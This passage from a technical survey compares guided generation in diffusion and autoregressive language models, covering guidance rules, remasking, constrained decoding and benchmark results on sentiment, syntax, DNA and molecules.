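- With γ = 2, the products are 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486 and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, and "good" gets 0.97.

This form needs a separate classifier. Classifier-free guidance replaces it with the model's own predictions. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) / p(x), and substituting this gives

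p_γ(x | y) ∝ p(x | y)^γ · p(x)^(1 − γ)

The model now has to make two predictions, one with the attribute as an input and one without. In the example, the model would give "good" 0.87 and "bad" 0.13 with positive sentiment as an input. With γ = 2, the products are 0.87² / 0.6 ≈ 1.26 and 0.13² / 0.4 ≈ 0.04, and "good" again gets 0.97.

### Guiding a denoising step

A diffusion model reaches its text through many partly corrupted versions, so guidance has to act on each denoising step. Let zₜ be the current version and zₛ the slightly cleaner one that follows it. For models that use masks or random tokens, Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, give both forms of the rule:

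- Classifier-based: p_γ(zₛ | zₜ, y) ∝ p(zₛ | zₜ) · p(y | zₛ, zₜ)^γ
- Classifier-free: p_γ(zₛ | zₜ, y) ∝ p(zₛ | zₜ, y)^γ · p(zₛ | zₜ)^(1 − γ)

The classifier-based form is hard to compute. For a single token, the products can be summed over the whole vocabulary, but a block of 256 tokens has far too many possible next versions to sum over. Schiff and colleagues therefore treat the positions as independent and score one change at a time, replacing one token of zₜ with one candidate and running the classifier on the result. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that still takes about 13 million classifier runs per denoising step. A faster approximation uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement from a single forward and backward pass. It treats replacing one token with another as a very small change, so the estimates can be poor.

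Classifier-free guidance avoids this problem. The network already outputs a separate distribution for each position, so the software only needs to combine two such outputs, one with the attribute and one without, position by position. Developers usually train one network to produce both by randomly leaving out the attribute during training, according to Kuleshov and colleagues. An instruction-tuned model may not need this training. Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, got both predictions from LLaDA by giving it two prompts, one asking for a sentence about a beverage and the other for a sentence about wine.

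In continuous diffusion, zₛ is a set of vectors, so the software can change it gradually. The gradient of the logarithm of Bayes' rule has two terms:

∇ log p(zₛ | zₜ, y) = ∇ log p(zₛ | zₜ) + ∇ log p(y | zₛ)

Here ∇ gives the direction in which to move the vectors, while the network's weights stay fixed. The first term pulls the vectors toward values that are likely under the diffusion model, and the second toward values that the classifier scores highly. In Diffusion-LM, Li and colleagues multiply the first term by a fluency weight λ and take three gradient steps at each denoising step. They found the fluency term essential for natural text, although earlier guidance methods for image diffusion had left it out.

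The denoising step of Diffusion-LM is a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the classifier's gradient g is roughly constant nearby, the combined objective of the denoising step and the classifier is highest at μ + σ²g/λ, so the classifier has more influence when λ is smaller or σ² is larger. If σ² is larger in the early, noisy steps, the classifier can change the draft a lot at first and only slightly near the end. This fits the explanation of Li and colleagues, who believe the method suits sentence structure because guidance affects the whole sequence in the early steps and individual words in the late ones.

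Guidance strengths are not comparable between continuous and discrete models. Koulischer and colleagues show that the usual discrete rule sharpens the distribution of clean texts, while the continuous rule sharpens the distributions of corrupted texts, which gives a different result. In the food example, suppose corruption replaces the word half of the time with a random choice between "good" and "bad". Sharpening with γ = 2 and then corrupting gives "good" a probability of 0.73, and corrupting and then sharpening gives 0.80. A fair comparison therefore requires measuring the whole trade-off between control and fluency over a range of guidance strengths for each model.

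### The same rule for autoregressive models

Bayes' rule works just as well one token at a time from left to right. FUDGE, a method that Yang and Klein (2021) introduced in *FUDGE*, multiplies an AR model's prediction for each candidate token by a classifier's score for the prefix that the token would complete:

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · p(y | x₁, …, xᵢ)

The classifier estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute, not whether the prefix already has it. Yang and Klein train it on every prefix of each labelled example, and to save time they score only the model's 200 most likely next tokens. In one test, the model had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have ended the line too early. The model wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

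With a perfect classifier, this method is exact. The full form of the rule multiplies each token's probability by p(y | x₁, …, xᵢ) / p(y | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). Over the whole text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y), which is Bayes' rule for the whole text. An AR model can therefore satisfy any requirement without revising a word if the classifier is right about every prefix. The cancellation works for any order of filling the blanks, so a masked diffusion model that fills one token at a time needs no revision either. Any advantage of diffusion in control must come from errors in the classifiers and models, or from the computation needed to find the right answer.

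The cancellation works only for γ = 1. At other strengths, the rescaling at each step depends on the text so far, so neither AR nor diffusion models sample exactly from p(x) · p(y | x)^γ.

AR models can also use gradients and classifier-free guidance. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the cached keys and values of the text so far before the model generates each token. It takes 3 to 10 small gradient steps toward a higher classifier score, with a penalty that keeps the predictions close to the original model's. These steps change the model's internal representation of the earlier text but not the words themselves, so PPLM cannot repair an earlier mistake, as Li and colleagues note.

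*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) runs an AR model with and without its prompt and combines the two next-token predictions using the γ rule. This nearly doubles the computation but needs no special training, because an AR model can continue a text whose beginning is missing. The second run can instead use a negative prompt, which describes what the text should avoid.

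The simplest method is rejection sampling, which generates whole texts and keeps only those with the desired attribute. It is exact for any model, provided there is a reliable test of the finished text. But if one text in a hundred passes, it takes about a hundred attempts to get one, and texts that meet a precise requirement may be far rarer.

### Estimating the unwritten text

FUDGE's classifier has to account for everything the model might still write, which in general can't be computed exactly. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love". An AR model can compute the probability of any one text, but finding this probability means summing over every text with that ending. For ten-token texts and a vocabulary of 50,257, the nine free positions allow about 2 × 10⁴² texts.

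One remedy is to train a much simpler model, of a type that makes such sums easy to compute, to imitate the AR model. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) uses the simple model's results to reweight the AR model's next-token predictions. According to *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), this guarantees that the output meets the constraint, so the simple model's errors can only make the text less natural. Methods that describe the constraint as a finite-state machine cannot express the nested structure of most programming languages. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that the simple models often make too little use of the preceding text, and adds a small neural network to correct this.

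In principle, diffusion's clearest advantage is that a masked diffusion model can handle the "love" example without a sum. The software puts "love" in the last position and the model fills the other nine blanks. The model was trained to predict missing words from any set of visible words, and the chain rule holds in any order, so an ideal network that filled one blank at a time would sample from exactly the right distribution.

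It applies only to particular words at known positions. If "love" may appear anywhere in the text, or if the requirement is politeness, a diffusion model faces the same kind of sum as an AR model, because a half-masked text also has a vast number of completions:

p(y | zₜ) = sum over completions x of p(x | zₜ) · p(y | x)

Before the first step, every position is blank, so a classifier has no more information than it would before the first word of an AR model's text. After that, diffusion helps if the sampler fills the most informative positions early. A diffusion model could settle the end of a sentence, or its main verb, while most of the rest is blank, whereas an AR model always reaches the end last. How much trained models use this freedom is an empirical question.

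AR models can also learn to use text to the right of a gap. For comparison with Diffusion-LM, Li and colleagues trained one on stories with the sentences rearranged so that the opening and ending came first and the middle last. The ending is then already in the prefix when the model writes the middle. The middle can be any length, whereas a masked diffusion model needs the number of blanks set in advance. But the AR model has to be trained on text in this arrangement, while a masked diffusion model can fill gaps anywhere without special training.

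### Judging a draft

A diffusion model's draft is corrupted, but an ordinary classifier has learned only from finished text. Suppose a masked model has reached "The food was [blank] good", where the blank will become "very" with probability 0.7 and "not" with probability 0.3. If a sentiment classifier gives the two finished sentences 0.95 and 0.1, the correct score for the draft is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.70. Filling the blank with the most likely word and running an ordinary classifier on the result would give 0.95 instead. Accurate scores require a classifier trained on corrupted text at every noise level, and a new one for each attribute. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on Diffusion-LM's noisy vectors.

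Guidance can also fail when the sampler fills several blanks at once. Suppose the draft is "The food was [blank] [blank]" and four endings are equally likely: "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad". Two are positive, and each of the four words alone leaves the chance of a positive ending at one half, so a classifier that scores one change at a time scores them all the same. Guidance then has no effect, and if the sampler fills both blanks in one step, half of the sentences come out negative at any value of γ. If it fills one blank first, guidance can then favor the right word for the other. FUDGE also avoids this problem, because an AR model always chooses the second word after the first. Guidance on a joint property therefore needs more denoising steps, which reduces the speed advantage of diffusion.

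Koulischer and colleagues avoid the separate classifier by keeping a running estimate of the probability that the text will have attribute y:

log p(y | zₛ) = log p(y | zₜ) + log p(zₛ | zₜ, y) − log p(zₛ | zₜ)

In the food example, the probability of a positive text starts at 0.62. If the model writes "good", the probability becomes 0.62 × 0.87 / 0.6 ≈ 0.9, which is the classifier's score for "good". In plain masked diffusion, the current text contains every token chosen so far, so the estimate is exact if the two predictions are exact. With random tokens, it is exact only for certain samplers.

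The running estimate also shows which words most affect the outcome. When LLaDA wrote sentences about dairy products, "cheddar" raised the estimated log-probability of the topic being cheese by 2.4, and "yogurt" lowered it by 6.8. The estimate can also set the strength of guidance away from an unwanted attribute. Koulischer and colleagues derive a strength of p / (1 − p), where p is the current probability of the attribute. Guidance is weak (0.11) when p is 10% and strong (9) when p is 90%.

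The same running sum works for the prefix of an AR model, since it follows from Bayes' rule alone. For text, Koulischer and colleagues found that a prompt naming the class to avoid worked as well as their method.

### Changing earlier choices

Guidance is least reliable at the start of generation, when the classifier has little information. A model that cannot revise its early choices therefore has to keep the ones made with the least reliable guidance.

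Plain masked diffusion cannot revise a token once it has filled it in. In *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025) call this the failure to remask and note that AR models share it. Their sampler, ReMDM, gives each visible token a probability σ of becoming a mask again, and fills extra blanks to compensate. To take a 100-token passage from 50 visible tokens to 60, plain masked diffusion fills 10 blanks. With σ = 0.2, ReMDM masks 10 visible tokens on average and fills 20 of the 50 blanks, which also leaves 60 visible. Because the network still works on passages with the usual share of masks, developers can add remasking to an already trained model. However, the sampler fills twice as many blanks in the step, which raises the risk of mismatched words.

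Remasking helps most when it removes incorrect words. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) argues that a sampler can't reliably find them by picking the words with the lowest confidence, because masked models learn only from masked positions, which makes their confidence in visible words unreliable. It instead trains a second network to detect the diffusion model's errors.

LLaDA2.1 is also trained to correct wrong words, and its sampler replaces a visible word when the model gives a different one a high enough probability. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) found that this can leave obvious errors in place. In "He felt very purple", the model gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but the best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", got only 0.12 and 0.11. Both were below the threshold of 0.5, so the sampler kept "purple". Yao's method turns the suspect word back into a mask, so that the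 model can predict it again after more of the text has been filled in. To prevent endless changes, it remasks each position at most once by default.

Schiff and colleagues consider uniform-state diffusion especially suitable for guidance because it needs none of these additions. When Koulischer and colleagues generated images of handwritten digits, the estimated probability of the final digit tended to rise later with random noise than with masks. They attribute the delay to the model's ability to revise its choices. Continuous diffusion can also revise everything until the last step, which rounds the vectors to words.

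### Control inside a block

Block diffusion brings back much of the left-to-right order. *CtrlDiff* (2025) guides it with a classifier that uses the finished blocks and the current draft, treating the positions within a block as independent. Unless the block is the last one, the classifier has to estimate all later blocks, much as FUDGE's classifier estimates all later tokens. A fixed ending in a later block cannot influence the words in the current one, and the sampler cannot repair a mistake in a finished block. A 256-token block, as in DiffusionGemma, holds roughly 190 English words, enough for a short answer or a paragraph, while a 16-token block holds about 12.

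The table shows how much of the case holds for each kind of model.

| Kind of model | Uses fixed text on the right | What a classifier can judge | Can change earlier tokens | Allows gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, whole passage | Yes, at known positions | Chosen words and blanks | Only with remasking or editing | No |
| Uniform-state, whole passage | Yes, but nothing marks the fixed words as reliable | A full text, partly random | Yes | No |
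| Continuous, whole passage | Yes | A full set of noisy vectors | Yes | Yes |
| Block diffusion | Only inside the current block | Finished blocks and the current draft | Only inside the current block, if the noise allows it | Only with Gaussian noise |
| Autoregressive | Only after training on rearranged text | The prefix | No | On the cached keys and values |

Only continuous diffusion over a whole passage has all four advantages. Diffusion-LM works this way, but it has only 80 million parameters and writes at most 64 tokens. The large diffusion models released in 2026 mostly write in blocks, which limits these advantages to a short stretch of text.

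## Experiments on controlling the output

Diffusion-LM has all four advantages described above, and its 2022 experiments cover a wider range of controls than most later ones. Much of the later work tests a single attribute, usually sentiment, on small models. Experiments with large diffusion models have mostly tested the format of the output or the accuracy of answers.

### Six controls on short texts

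Li and colleagues trained Diffusion-LM on two small collections, one of 50,000 restaurant reviews and one of 98,000 five-sentence stories. They set it six tasks:

- Semantic content: mention a given fact, such as that a restaurant serves Japanese food.
- Parts of speech: follow a given sequence of word types, such as pronoun, verb, determiner, noun.
- Syntax tree: match a given grammatical structure for the whole sentence.
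- Syntax spans: put a given kind of phrase at given positions, such as a verb phrase from the seventh word to the tenth.
- Length: come within two words of a target length.
- Infilling: write the sentence that connects a given opening to a given ending.

Li and colleagues drew 200 targets for each task and generated 50 texts per target. Diffusion-LM needed a classifier for only the first four tasks. The baselines on the first five tasks included PPLM and FUDGE, which steered an AR model that Li and colleagues trained from scratch. The strongest baseline was GPT-2, fine-tuned separately for each task on pairs of a requirement and a matching text. It generated text by ordinary sampling or by beam search, which keeps the four most probable partial texts at each step.

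The table gives success rates in percent, with fluency scores in brackets. The fluency score measures how improbable the text is under another fine-tuned GPT-2, so lower is better.

| Task | PPLM | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2, sampling | Fine-tuned GPT-2, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic content | 9.9 (5.32) | 69.9 (2.83) | 81.2 (2.55) | 72.5 (2.87) | 89.9 (1.78) |
| Parts of speech | – | 27.0 (7.96) | 90.0 (5.16) | 89.5 (4.72) | 93.0 (3.31) |
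| Syntax tree | – | 17.9 (3.39) | 86.0 (3.71) | 64.8 (5.72) | 76.4 (3.24) |
| Syntax spans | – | 54.2 (4.03) | 93.8 (2.53) | 26.3 (2.88) | 54.4 (2.19) |
| Length | – | 46.9 (3.11) | 99.9 (2.16) | 98.1 (3.84) | 100.0 (1.83) |

Diffusion-LM averages 90% success over the five tasks, and FUDGE averages 43%. FUDGE would be exact with a perfect classifier, so its failures come from classifier errors. Li and colleagues explain that after a single mistake in the prefix, the classifier assigns a low probability to every continuation and so can no longer guide generation. For length and spans, the classifier must also predict how the rest of the sentence will go, which is hard to learn.

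The fine-tuned GPT-2 comes much closer to Diffusion-LM. With beam search, it beats Diffusion-LM on semantic content and parts of speech, ties on length, and writes more fluent text on all five tasks. Diffusion-LM does better on the two tasks that depend most on planning ahead, by 10 points on syntax trees and 39 on spans. In one sample, Diffusion-LM wrote "family friendly Indian food" where the tree called for a phrase one word shorter. It then left out the conjunction that should have followed, so the rest of the sentence still matched. An autoregressive model could also have made this correction, because the conjunction comes after the extra word, but FUDGE's sentence for the same tree broke off after five words.

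GPT-2 needed labelled pairs and a new training run for each kind of control, while Diffusion-LM needed only a classifier. But Diffusion-LM was a worse language model, with an NLL bound of 2.28 on the reviews, against 1.77 for an equivalent autoregressive transformer, and 3.88 against 3.05 on the stories. It also took seven times as long as the transformer to generate text, even with only 200 denoising steps. With control, it was 1.5 times slower than FUDGE and 60 times faster than PPLM.

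### Several requirements at once, and gaps in a text

Classifiers are easy to combine because the software can add their log-probabilities and follow the gradient of the sum. When Li and colleagues asked for a particular fact and syntax tree together, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8% on the fact and 74.8% on the tree. FUDGE scored 61.7% and 15.4%, and two fine-tuned GPT-2 models, combined by multiplying their predictions, scored 61.7% and 29.2%. But Diffusion-LM also got its worst fluency score here, 5.92, against 2.77 for the GPT-2 pair. When the researchers asked for a fact and a sequence of parts of speech, Diffusion-LM scored 63.7% and 69.1%, with about the same fluency as FUDGE. The GPT-2 pair fell to 29.4% and 10.5%.

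Combining requirements tests the case for plug-in control more fairly than single tasks do, because collecting labelled examples of every combination soon becomes impractical. But multiplying the predictions of two models is a crude way to combine requirements, and Li and colleagues did not train GPT-2 on examples labelled for both.

In the infilling test, each model wrote the missing middle sentence of a short story. Diffusion-LM generated several candidates and kept the one most similar to the others, to filter out odd ones. It scored 7.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written sentence, while an AR model trained on rearranged stories scored 6.7. Human judges rated them 0.37 and 0.39 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. Two methods for making an ordinary left-to-right model take the ending into account scored below 2 on BLEU. Diffusion-LM therefore did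 about as well as the AR model specially trained for the task, without such training itself.

### Sentiment and toxicity

Diffusion-LM needs classifiers trained on its noisy vectors, so it can't use existing ones. *SSD-LM* (Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2022) can, as long as they share its tokenizer. It represents each token as a vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary, set to +5 for the token itself and −5 for all others, and adds Gaussian noise to the vector. At each step the model predicts a probability for every word at every position. The classifier takes as input the average of its own word embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, and its gradient is used to adjust the prediction. This average does not represent a real sentence, so the classifier's output is approximate, especially in the early steps.

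SSD-LM has 400 million parameters, was trained on OpenWebText, and generates text in blocks of 25 tokens. Han and colleagues steered it with a publicly available sentiment classifier trained on tweets. They generated 600 continuations of 15 short prompts, steering half of the continuations toward positive sentiment and half toward negative, and checked the results with a different classifier trained on Yelp reviews. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2. The table shows the results for 50-token texts.

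| Method | What the user must train | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | classifier | 59.1 | 8.4 |
| PPLM | classifier | 60.7 | 29.0 |
| MuCoLa (gradient-based AR decoding) | classifier | 86.0 | 27.8 |
| DExperts | small language models | 94.8 | 37.1 |
| GeDi | small language model | 99.2 | 107.3 |
| M&M LM (repeated random edits) | nothing | 68.6 | 122.3 |
| SSD-LM | nothing | 94.1 | 23.1 |

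GeDi and DExperts, which use small models to reweight the next-token predictions of a large AR model, reached higher accuracy than SSD-LM but produced less fluent text. The accuracy gap between DExperts and SSD-LM is about four texts in 600, too few to rank them. FUDGE's perplexity looks best, but Han and colleagues warn that very low perplexity can indicate degenerate text. They took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and tried many settings for their own model, which favours SSD-LM somewhat. The classifier that guided SSD-LM rated 99.0% of its texts correct, five points more than an independent classifier did, so some of the apparent control was specific to the guiding classifier.

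SSD-LM was also very slow. With 1,000 denoising steps, it took 25 seconds to write 25 tokens.

*David helps Goliath* (2023) introduced the follow-up model, SSD-2. Han's group scaled the design to 13 billion parameters, trained it to follow instructions, and used a small specialised diffusion model to steer the large general one during generation. Users can therefore change the large model's behaviour by training only the small one. GeDi and DExperts had already used small models to steer large AR models, so the idea doesn't depend on diffusion.

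*CtrlDiff* (2025) applied classifier guidance to block diffusion with masks. It also uses a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, to set the length of each block based on the text so far. The sentiment test again used 15 opening phrases, and both people and a classifier judged the results.

| Method | Accuracy, human judges (%) | Accuracy, classifier (%) | Perplexity | Fluency, human judges (out of 5) |
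|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL (AR, trained with control codes) | 87.1 | 96.6 | 37.4 | 4.19 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 217.3 | 3.18 |
| Weighted decoding (AR) | 71.9 | 52.2 | 31.7 | 3.62 |
| PPLM (AR) | 72.8 | 78.8 | 46.6 | 3.95 |
| CtrlDiff | 84.9 | 84.1 | 35.2 | 4.48 |

CtrlDiff controls sentiment better than weighted decoding and PPLM, the other two methods tested that leave the language model unchanged. It comes second to CTRL, which learned its control codes in training. Huang and Tang, who built CtrlDiff, say it has the lowest perplexity of the methods that need no retraining, but their own results show a lower figure for weighted decoding. They did not test FUDGE, GeDi or DExperts, the AR methods that did best in the SSD-LM comparison.

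In their test of guidance strength, stronger control made the text less fluent. As γ rose from 0.5 to 1 to 3, the share of texts the classifier accepted rose from 58.3% to 84.1% to 90.5%, but perplexity also rose, from 30.6 to 35.2 to 56.7. Human ratings of fluency fell from 4.51 at γ = 0.5 to 3.89 at γ = 3. One sample with negative guidance begins "Once upon a time" and continues with a string of invented atrocities, which passes a sentiment classifier but is a poor continuation.

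### Diffusion for the plan, AR for the words

Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*, split the work between the two kinds of model:

1. A diffusion model reads the prompt and generates 768 numbers that represent the meaning of a possible continuation. It learned this code from Sentence-T5, an existing network that turns sentences into vectors.
2. If the user wants a particular attribute, a classifier pushes these numbers toward it at each denoising step.
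3. A small network turns the numbers into eight vectors that an AR model can read as if they were extra words in the prompt.
4. The AR model writes the text.

The classifier works on a summary of the entire continuation before the AR model writes it, and a classifier as simple as logistic regression is enough. Lovelace and colleagues also add a little noise to the numbers in step 3, during both training and generation, so that the AR model learns to compensate for small errors in the plan. With maximum noise, the AR model ignores the plan.

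To test whether the method could keep text from becoming toxic, they generated 25 continuations for each of 5,000 neutral prompts and scored them with Perspective, an online toxicity classifier. Because Perspective's scores change over time, they also rescored the published outputs of other methods with its current version. Their texts were less toxic, more fluent and more varied than those of every other method they tested. Steering sentiment worked about as well, though strong guidance made the texts less varied.

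The diffusion model runs only once per text, so it takes up a smaller share of the generation time as texts get longer. Generating 32 tokens took 7.4 times as long as with GPT-2 alone, and 256 tokens took 1.7 times as long. DExperts took 3.6 times as long and PPLM 270 times. The method works for controlling general qualities such as tone and topic. Sentence-T5's encoding captures little of a sentence's exact wording, so a plan encoded with it can't require a particular word or sentence structure. Diffusion-LM did best at those kinds of control.

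### Genomes and molecules

The most careful comparison of guided diffusion with guided AR generation uses DNA and small molecules written as strings of symbols, not ordinary language. In *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, Schiff and colleagues applied the same guidance rules to AR, masked and uniform-state models of both.

For DNA, the models had to generate sequences of 32,768 bases for a requested species, one of ten. The table gives the F1 score of a separate classifier at recognising that species, where 1 is perfect. The figure in brackets measures how easily another classifier could tell the generated sequences from real ones. The best value is 0.5, which means that the classifier could only guess.

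| Guidance strength γ | AR | Masked diffusion | Uniform-state diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 (0.53) | 0.88 (0.51) | 0.91 (0.52) |
| 2 | 0.81 (0.90) | 0.91 (0.74) | 0.93 (0.61) |
| 3 | 0.74 (0.97) | 0.78 (0.93) | 0.94 (0.87) |

Without extra guidance, the three models perform similarly. Stronger guidance makes the AR model worse both at control and at producing sequences that resemble real DNA. The uniform-state model keeps gaining control, as one would expect of a model that can revise its earlier choices, but its sequences become much easier to tell from real DNA. Schiff and colleagues write that its metrics improve with stronger guidance, but only the control metric does. The diffusion models needed 512 steps, while the AR model needed 32,768.

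In the molecule test, each model generated 1,024 strings, and the goal was to maximise either the number of rings in the molecule or a score for drug-likeness. The table gives the results for rings. The training molecules have 1.74 rings on average.

| Model and guidance | Valid molecules | New molecules | Average rings in new molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR, classifier-free | 441 | 78 | 4.83 |
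| Masked diffusion, classifier-free | 90 | 60 | 5.26 |
| Uniform-state diffusion, classifier-free | 998 | 216 | 4.88 |
| AR, FUDGE | 281 | 104 | 4.89 |
| AR, PPLM | 1,010 | 141 | 1.92 |
| Masked diffusion, classifier | 113 | 86 | 4.75 |
| Uniform-state diffusion, classifier | 897 | 432 | 4.84 |

At about the same number of rings, the uniform-state model with a classifier found four times as many new molecules as the AR model with FUDGE. Masked diffusion did poorly because about nine in ten of its strings did not describe a possible molecule. The uniform-state model's advantage disappeared for drug-likeness, where both it and the AR model averaged 0.61. The AR model found 53 new molecules and the uniform-state model found 64.

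On molecules, the AR model had a disadvantage unrelated to guidance, because it modeled the training distribution less well. Its perplexity was 2.19, against at most 2.02 for the uniform-state diffusion model. The DNA results are stronger evidence that the diffusion model is easier to control, because there the AR model had the better perplexity, 2.88 against 3.15, and still did worse at controlled generation.

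It is unclear how far this carries over to language. The DNA models have a vocabulary of 12 symbols and the molecule models 40. Schiff and colleagues found that uniform-state diffusion falls behind as the vocabulary grows, and on Amazon reviews, with 30,522 tokens, its perplexity was 27.3 against 21.7 for the AR model. They tested guidance on small images but not on text. On images it halved the usual error score of the masked model, but they did not include an AR model for comparison.

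### Guaranteed formats

Software often needs output in an exact format, such as JSON (a common notation for structured data) or a program that compiles. Constrained decoding, a mature solution for AR models, checks the text so far against a grammar and blocks any next token that would make a valid result impossible. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) explains that most of these methods depend on left-to-right order, so they don't carry over to a diffusion model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in the text.

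*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) presents the first method that lets diffusion models follow the grammars of languages such as C++ and JSON, where brackets can nest to any depth. When the model proposes a token for a blank, the method accepts it only if the draft could still be completed to fit the grammar. To check this, it represents all possible completions as a pattern and uses formal language theory to test whether any text fits both the pattern and the grammar, without listing the texts. With this method, several diffusion models produced valid programs and data more often, and correct ones more often too.

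Filling several blanks at once complicates the check. Suppose the output must be four balanced brackets and the draft is "( _ _ )". A closing bracket is acceptable in the second place, because the draft can become "( ) ( )", and in the third place, because it can become "( ( ) )". If the software checks the two proposals separately and accepts both, it gets "( ) ) )", which is unbalanced. This is the same problem as in the New York example, and the software must either check proposals one after another or choose them jointly.

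*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) fills the blanks jointly for simpler formats that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. It treats the model's predictions for the blanks as independent, removes every combination that breaks the format, and samples exactly from what remains. In the bracket example, suppose the model gives an opening bracket a probability of 0.6 in the second place and 0.5 in the third. The two valid fillings get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the software picks the nested form 60% of the time. The method guarantees the format at every step, but it can't handle unlimited nesting or repair mismatches that the format allows. For example, a rule that asks for any two capitalised words would still allow "New Angeles".

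These methods bring diffusion models closer to the control that AR models already had. Their reported gains are over diffusion models without constraints, so they don't show that diffusion is the better choice for structured output. The ability to fix tokens anywhere in a text can also be misused.

### Steering toward better answers

Yang and colleagues introduce Sigma, the one large continuous model, as having steerable trajectories, and they name structured editing among the advantages of continuous diffusion. In their experiments, however, they steer it toward more accurate answers and never toward a particular sentiment, topic or sentence structure.

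Sigma has two ways to control its output. The first is the guidance described earlier, which exaggerates the influence of the preceding text. It needs no special training because many training passages begin in the middle of a document, so the model already learns to predict a block with nothing before it. Yang and colleagues run the predictions with and without the preceding text in one pass, which adds less than 5% to the time.

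The second control, score temperature, exaggerates the model's correction to its current draft. If z/α is the noisy draft, rescaled to the size of clean vectors, and e is the model's prediction of the clean vectors, the sampler uses

z/α + (1/τ) · [e − z/α]

Setting τ = 1 gives the ordinary prediction. If a number in the draft is 0.2 and the model predicts 0.3, τ = 0.5 doubles the correction and gives 0.4. Yang and colleagues got their best results with τ = 0.1. Using both controls helped more than using either alone, and both worked better on the vectors than on the token probabilities.

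Sharper predictions are usually less varied, which matters when a user can generate many attempts and check them. Yang and colleagues measured this by the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On the MBPP programming tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Sigma started behind the Nemotron model of the same size but overtook it as k rose, so its attempts covered more of the possible solutions. AR models offer a similar trade-off through sampling temperature, and classifier-free guidance works on them too, so the result shows a useful setting more than a new kind of control.

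### DiffusionGemma's demonstrations

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives three demonstrations at a larger scale than any of the guidance experiments. In the first, the models had to give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before their reasoning. Gemma 4, the AR parent model, wrote −1, worked through the calculation, arrived at −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 in the next denoising step and then to −25 as the reasoning formed in the same block. It finished in five steps.

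The example illustrates the advantage of revision well, but it is a single prompt, and both models ran with thinking off. With thinking on, Gemma 4 can do the calculation before it answers, which avoids the problem but uses more tokens. Gemma 4 also scores higher than DiffusionGemma on nearly every mathematics test, so the ability to revise has not made the diffusion model better at arithmetic in general.

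In the second demonstration, DiffusionGemma extracted data into a strict JSON format and corrected a bug in a Python program, each in two or three denoising steps. Most of the output was predictable from the format or copied from the prompt, so the model could settle many positions at once. This makes generation faster but, unlike constrained decoding, doesn't guarantee valid output.

The third is Sudoku. The released DiffusionGemma solved none of the test puzzles. The DiffusionGemma Team then trained small LoRA adapters on a public set of puzzles, which raised accuracy to 84.4% and cut the average number of denoising steps from about 41 to 11. Training all the weights gave just over 85% accuracy on 4,096 held-out puzzles. The released model could already attend in both directions and revise its guesses, but those abilities were not enough without training on the task.

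The team reports no AR baseline. An AR model trained on the same puzzles might do much worse. The 8% that Qwen3-8B scored in the tests by Bertolani and colleagues suggests this, but Qwen3-8B had no such training. Fine-tuning Gemma 4 on the same puzzles would show how much of the 84.4% comes from diffusion.

### Compared with simply asking

Most of these experiments tried to control models that could not follow instructions. With an instruction-tuned model, a user can ask for a cheerful 14-word review of a Japanese restaurant. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma both meet nearly all such conditions in IFEval. When the format must be exact, constrained decoding guarantees it for AR models too. Diffusion models also benefit from instructions, since prompting matched the guidance of Koulischer and colleagues.

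The objection is strong for sentiment, toxicity, topic and length, which make up most of the evidence for guided diffusion on text. It is weaker for sentence structure. Even after thousands of examples of the spans task, the fine-tuned GPT-2 put the right phrase in the right place only about half of the time. A much larger AR model might do far better, but IFEval has no similar task. Asking a model for something also doesn't guarantee that it will comply, whereas a masked diffusion model that holds certain tokens fixed will always include them. An AR model can do the same for fixed text by copying it into place, but it writes the words before that point without seeing the fixed text, unless the prompt includes it.

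Few tests compare diffusion and autoregressive models of similar size. For text, two come closest. Diffusion-LM, tested against the fine-tuned GPT-2 with small models and narrow data, won two of five tasks but was less fluent. DiffusionGemma, tested against Gemma 4 with instructions in the prompt and no guidance, trailed by about a point on IFEval and by 7 to 15 points on the customer-service tasks of Tau2. Schiff and colleagues matched the two kinds of model most closely and found that diffusion gave better control, but they tested DNA and molecules rather than text. There is no published result for a pair like Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma on Diffusion-LM's syntax tasks or its combined requirements. Such a test would show whether guidance still helps when both models can follow instructions in the prompt.

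## Measurements of decoding order, steps and speed

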